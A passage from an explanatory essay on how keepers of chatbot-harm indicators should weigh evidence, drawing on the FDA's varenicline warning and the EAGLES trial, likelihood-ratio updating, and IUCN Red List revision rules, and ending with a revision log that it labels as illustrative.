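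Like reports about chatbots, these reports were hard to interpret because many of the patients might have become ill anyway. Quitting nicotine can itself cause agitation and low mood, and smoking is especially common among people with some mental illnesses. FDA reviewers found no clear link between nicotine patches and suicidal thoughts, which gave some reason to doubt that withdrawal explained all the reports. But people may be more likely to report problems with a new drug.

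In July 2009 the FDA ordered boxed warnings for varenicline and for bupropion, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for quitting smoking. The evidence for the warnings was weak, but the FDA also required the manufacturers to run a large trial that could show whether the warnings were needed.

Pfizer, which makes varenicline, asked the FDA to remove the warning in 2014, before the trial had finished. FDA (2015) describes the evidence available by then. In five pooled trials with 1,907 patients, the risk ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.36). Four observational studies, each with at least 10,000 varenicline users, also found no clear increase in serious psychiatric events. But the agency suspected that doctors who had heard about the reports were giving varenicline to healthier patients, which would make the drug look safer than it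 was. The studies also left out some symptoms that patients had reported. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label* reports that the agency's advisers voted to wait for the trial.

The same bias could affect research on chatbots. If psychiatrists start advising patients with psychosis to avoid chatbots, later surveys of users will find fewer relapses even if they are as harmful as before.

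### The EAGLES trial

*Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial, known as EAGLES. The researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers in 16 countries to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. About half had a history of mental illness. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and they followed participants for another 12. Everyone took two kinds of pill and wore a patch. At most one of the three was active, so neither participants nor staff knew which treatment anyone was getting.

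At every visit, trained interviewers asked 25 questions about psychiatric symptoms. The main outcome was a moderate or severe event in any of 16 categories, which ranged from agitation to suicide. Anxiety, depression, hostility and "feeling abnormal" counted only if they were severe, because the researchers expected them to be common.

| Participants treated | Varenicline | Bupropion | Patch | Placebo | Varenicline compared with placebo, in percentage points |
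|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,984 with no psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% | −1.28 (−2.40 to −0.15) |
| 4,074 with a psychiatric history | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% | +1.59 (−0.42 to +3.59) |

The last column comes from a statistical model, so it differs slightly from simple subtraction. The result for people without a psychiatric history is clearly reassuring. For people with one, the interval includes zero difference but also about 36 extra events per 1,000 patients. In that group, severe events were about equally common on varenicline (1.4%) and placebo (1.3%). The drug also worked, with 33.5% of people on varenicline across both groups going without smoking from week 9 to week 12, compared with 12.5% on placebo.

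In September 2016, ten of the FDA's advisers voted to remove varenicline's boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it, according to MDedge's *FDA panel gives nod to removing boxed warning on varenicline*. In December the FDA (2016) removed it, but kept a leaflet for patients and an ordinary warning on the label. The agency said that the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially for people with a mental illness.

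### Criticisms of EAGLES

Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, opposed the removal. Its *Testimony Before the FDA’s Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* called the trial "incapable of detecting" the increased risk. Its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, reports that FDA scientists found at least six major flaws, and warns that other companies will now run similar trials to remove their own warnings. Pink Sheet's *Removing Pfizer's Chantix Boxed Warning A One-Off, Committee Says* reports that some of the FDA's advisers also did not want the decision to set a precedent.

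Celia Winchell, who led the FDA's clinical review team, told the advisers that the written descriptions of events were "unusually uninformative" and that many seemed automatically generated. FDA reviewers also asked whether Pfizer's payments to investigators might indicate bias, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer's Chantix Warning May Remain As FDA Raises Trial Concerns*. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of the bupropion product, funded the trial, and their employees helped design it.

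Because staff didn't know who was taking what, careless recording would probably have affected all four groups. That would be more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one, so this criticism weakens the reassuring result. But "incapable" is too strong, because the trial did pick up psychiatric symptoms. Events were nearly three times as common among people with a psychiatric history as among the rest (5.8% and 2.1%), much as the researchers had expected.

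Other limits are harder to answer. Anthenelli and colleagues enrolled only people whose mental illness was stable, and excluded anyone at high risk of suicide. There was one suicide, in the placebo group, and they acknowledge that the trial was too small to compare suicides between groups. The size of the difference between varenicline and placebo also depends on which events are counted. The FDA's announcement used a different count of "clinically significant" events, which occurred in 12.2% of people with a psychiatric history on varenicline and 9.5% on placebo.

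### Why chatbots are harder to test

A trial like EAGLES would be harder to run on chatbots. EAGLES lasted more than three years, and varenicline did not change in that time, whereas several chatbot models would be replaced during a trial of that length. The drug also had a convincing placebo, but people know whether they are talking to a chatbot, though they need not know which version. The FDA could order the manufacturers to pay for a trial, while California's law on companion chatbots requires yearly reports from operators but not experiments.

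The participants wanted to stop smoking, and earlier trials had shown that the drugs helped, so an ethics committee could approve the study despite the possible harm. Nobody has a comparable need for a chatbot that agrees with delusions, so researchers would have to test a safer version against the existing one.

Events also have to be common enough to compare between groups. EAGLES achieved this by combining many symptoms into one outcome. Only ten of the 4,074 people with a psychiatric history had moderate or severe psychosis, and they were spread over four groups, so even this trial could not have settled whether varenicline causes psychosis. A chatbot trial of the same size would need a similarly broad outcome, such as any serious loss of sleep, agitation or growing certainty in an unfounded belief.

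### Updating a probability

While they wait for a decisive trial, the keepers can track how probable a claim is. Suppose they believe there is a 30% chance that heavy companion use makes people lonelier. A study then finds more loneliness among heavy users, and they judge that this result was four times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, for example 60% against 15%. That number is called the likelihood ratio. The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

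new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

| Step | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 | 30% |
| A study finds a result four times likelier if the claim is true | 0.43 × 4 = 1.71 | 63% |
| A replication fails, a result three times likelier if the claim is false | 1.71 ÷ 3 = 0.57 | 36% |

The claim ends up slightly more probable than it was at the start, because the original study was somewhat stronger evidence than the failed replication. It would be a mistake to declare the claim refuted or to leave its probability at 63%.

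The hard part is choosing the ratios. *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events from varenicline, bupropion and nicotine* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) calculated them for EAGLES to find out whether the trial's non-significant results were evidence of safety or too imprecise to tell. Each ratio compared the evidence for an increase in risk of roughly the size the trial's planners had assumed (5.3 percentage points for people with a psychiatric history) with the evidence for no increase. For varenicline in that group, the ratio was 0.52, which is inconclusive and would lower a 30% belief in harm to 18%. In people without a psychiatric history, it was 0.08, which would lower the same belief to about 3%.

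The ratio depends heavily on how large a harm one expects. If the same calculation assumes an increase of about 1.6 points instead of 5.3, the ratio for people with a psychiatric history becomes 2.6 in favour of harm, and a 30% belief rises to 53%. Assuming 1.6 points is unfair because it copies the trial's own result, but it shows how easily someone could get the answer they want by choosing the size after seeing the data. The keepers should set the expected size beforehand, as they should the prior.

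### Studies that share data or flaws

The keepers can multiply the ratios of several studies together only if the studies are independent of each other, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Otherwise the keepers must ask how likely the new result was given the result they already had.

Suppose a second team also finds more loneliness among heavy users. Lonely people may simply chat more, and if that misled the first team, it would probably mislead the second. The keepers might judge that, given the first result, the second had a 90% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, a ratio of only 1.5.

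| The new study | Likelihood ratio | Probability rises from 63% to |
|---|---|---|
| Is fully independent | 4 | 87% |
| Has new participants but the same flaw | 1.5 | 72% |
| Reanalyses the same data in the same way | 1 | 63% (no change) |

The main studies that link chatbot use with loneliness or lower wellbeing belong in the middle row, because people in all of them chose how much to chat. Reassuring results also call for caution. Guingrich and Graziano's trial and Li's trial both tested a few weeks of light use, so they would have missed any harm that requires longer or heavier use.

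### What a failed replication can mean

A replication can fail for several reasons, and each calls for a different revision:

| Explanation | How to check it | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The original result was chance | Combine the studies after shrinking the original estimate | Retire the indicator once another independent study agrees |
| The model changed | Run both models on the same recorded conversations | Date it, so that it applies only to the versions studied |
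| The population differed | Compare both kinds of user within one study | Narrow it to the group in which the harm appeared |
| The measure differed | Use both measures on the same people | Redefine it to specify which measure counts |

The evidence on bupropion shows how a difference in measurement can change a conclusion. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, concludes that the drug significantly increases psychiatric side effects. Over 95% of the data behind that conclusion came from the EAGLES trial, which had found no significant increase. The reviewers suggest that the results differ because they counted events of any severity, while the trial's main outcome left out mild ones. In EAGLES, insomnia of any severity affected 12% of people on bupropion and 7% on placebo. Neither result refutes the other, but an indicator defined only as "psychiatric side effects" would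 be too vague to use. Folk and Dunn's two measures of loneliness raise the same problem.

EAGLES also shows how uncertain a difference between populations can be. Varenicline users had fewer events than the placebo group among people without a psychiatric history, but more among people with one. A test of whether the drugs' effects differed between the two populations gave a p-value of 0.065. The difference is a reason to keep monitoring people with a psychiatric history, but it doesn't prove that varenicline harms them.

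People who like an indicator can nearly always find a difference between two studies to explain away a failure. The keepers should therefore treat chance as the default explanation. Anyone who prefers another explanation should name a study that would test it and a deadline for running it. If there is no result by then, the panel should decide as though that explanation were wrong. It should allow more time if the only obstacle was a company's refusal to provide data, because otherwise companies could get indicators retired by withholding data.

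### Quick revision and comparable trends

Researchers and regulators can't tell whether harm is rising when an indicator's definition keeps changing. A developer could also hide a bad trend by redefining the indicator each year. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) faced a similar problem with its Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. It decided to keep its criteria stable so that constant revisions would not obscure real changes.

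The argument for quick revision is that a stable indicator may be consistently wrong. If users' slang changes or a new model encourages delusions in a new way, an old detector will produce a smooth trend that misses the problem. Waiting a year to update the detector could leave people at risk.

A framework can largely satisfy both sides by keeping a version history and recording the reason for every change. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) require assessors to code each change of category as genuine or due to another cause, such as new information or revised criteria. In one example, the estimate for a species rises from 150 animals to 400, which moves it to a lower category of threat. If the known population grew from 150 to 350 and surveyors found another 50 animals, the change is genuine. If the known population grew only to 200 and surveyors found another 200, assessors must code the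 change as new information, because the growth alone would not have changed the category.

Suppose a chatbot developer finds signs of emotional reliance in 0.15% of weekly users one year and 0.24% the next, after broadening the definition. Under the old definition, the later figure would have been 0.17%, so only 0.02 percentage points of the rise are genuine and the other 0.07 come from the new wording. The keepers could correct evidence statements at any time but change measurement rules only once a year, except to fix errors or respond to an urgent danger. They should also run the old rule beside the new one for at least 12 months, applying both to conversations before the company deletes them.

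### Whether removal should need stronger evidence

Under the IUCN's rules, assessors move a species to a higher threat category without delay, but to a lower one only after it has qualified for the lower category for five years. They correct mistakes at once in either direction. The argument for the five-year delay is that wrongly relaxing protection can do more damage than wrongly keeping it. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) gives the example of the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that moved to a lower category in 1996. Its population then fell by 90%, and by 2008 it was critically endangered. The timing alone doesn't prove that the reclassification caused the decline.

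Another reason for caution with harm indicators is that companies have more money and motivation to challenge them than users have to defend them. Once an indicator is gone, people may also stop collecting the data that would show it was needed.

Indicators that are easy to add and hard to remove will pile up, and staff who check hundreds of them will pay less attention to each. Keeping a mistaken warning can also harm people. Anthenelli and colleagues argue that fears about varenicline discouraged doctors from prescribing an effective treatment, which left smokers at risk of disease. Regulators added the drug's boxed warning on the basis of a few hundred unverified reports and removed it only seven years later, after a trial of 8,000 people. No affordable trial could meet that standard of evidence for rarer harms.

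Decisions about an indicator are best kept separate from decisions about the safeguards attached to it. Continuing to count something burdens users little if the company protects their privacy, so the indicator's keepers can reasonably demand strong evidence before they stop. A restriction burdens users every day, so the people who want to keep it should have to justify it again at each review. The FDA made a similar distinction in 2016, when it removed the most prominent warning but kept an ordinary one and went on asking for reports. For the same reason, the proposed rules make indicators easier to add than to retire. One sound study can be enough to add an indicator, but retiring a contested one normally takes two and a larger majority.

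### A specimen revision log

The following illustrative log uses real studies, but the indicator, its versions and the decisions are invented. The indicator treats heavy use of a companion chatbot as a sign that someone may be lonely, without assuming that the chatbot caused the loneliness.

| Version and date | New evidence | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, March 2025 | Fang and colleagues: people who chatted longer were lonelier | Added as provisional, for users in the top tenth by daily time. No safeguard yet |
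| 1.1, later in 2025 | Their revised paper: no significant effect of voice or topic | No change of status, because the indicator rests on time spent. Citation updated |
| 1.2, end of 2025 | Guingrich and Graziano, and Li: no clear difference in loneliness between a chatbot and a solitary task | No change of status. Both trials were too small, and use too light, to count as failed replications |
| 1.3, spring 2026 | Folk and Dunn: social chatbot use predicted later isolation on one measure but not on a broader one | Still provisional, because nobody has repeated the result. Optional time limit added for 12 months |
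| 2.0, September 2026 | Zhang and colleagues: sustained use went with less time with other people and lower wellbeing | Narrowed to heavy use with a fall in time spent with others. Coded as new information. Version 1 continues alongside for 12 months |
| 2.1, December 2026 | A trial in which people stopped using AI and became less lonely; a one-off survey by Sahandi and Banks | No change of status, because neither tests heavy companion use over time. Certainty is low for the association and very low for cause |

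The log should also record evidence that affects how people interpret the indicator. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that, four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. Heavy use alone is therefore a poor reason to call someone addicted, and the entry for version 1.2 should mention this.

The indicator has stayed provisional for nearly two years, so it will lapse in March 2027 unless the panel renews it. Renewal would be reasonable, since new studies keep appearing and the only safeguard is one that users can decline. The indicator could become supported if another team followed companion users for a year and found that heavy use with shrinking social contact predicted loneliness on the same scale, provided that this finding raised the certainty to moderate. It would become contested if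 a large study of such users ruled out any difference in loneliness big enough to matter.
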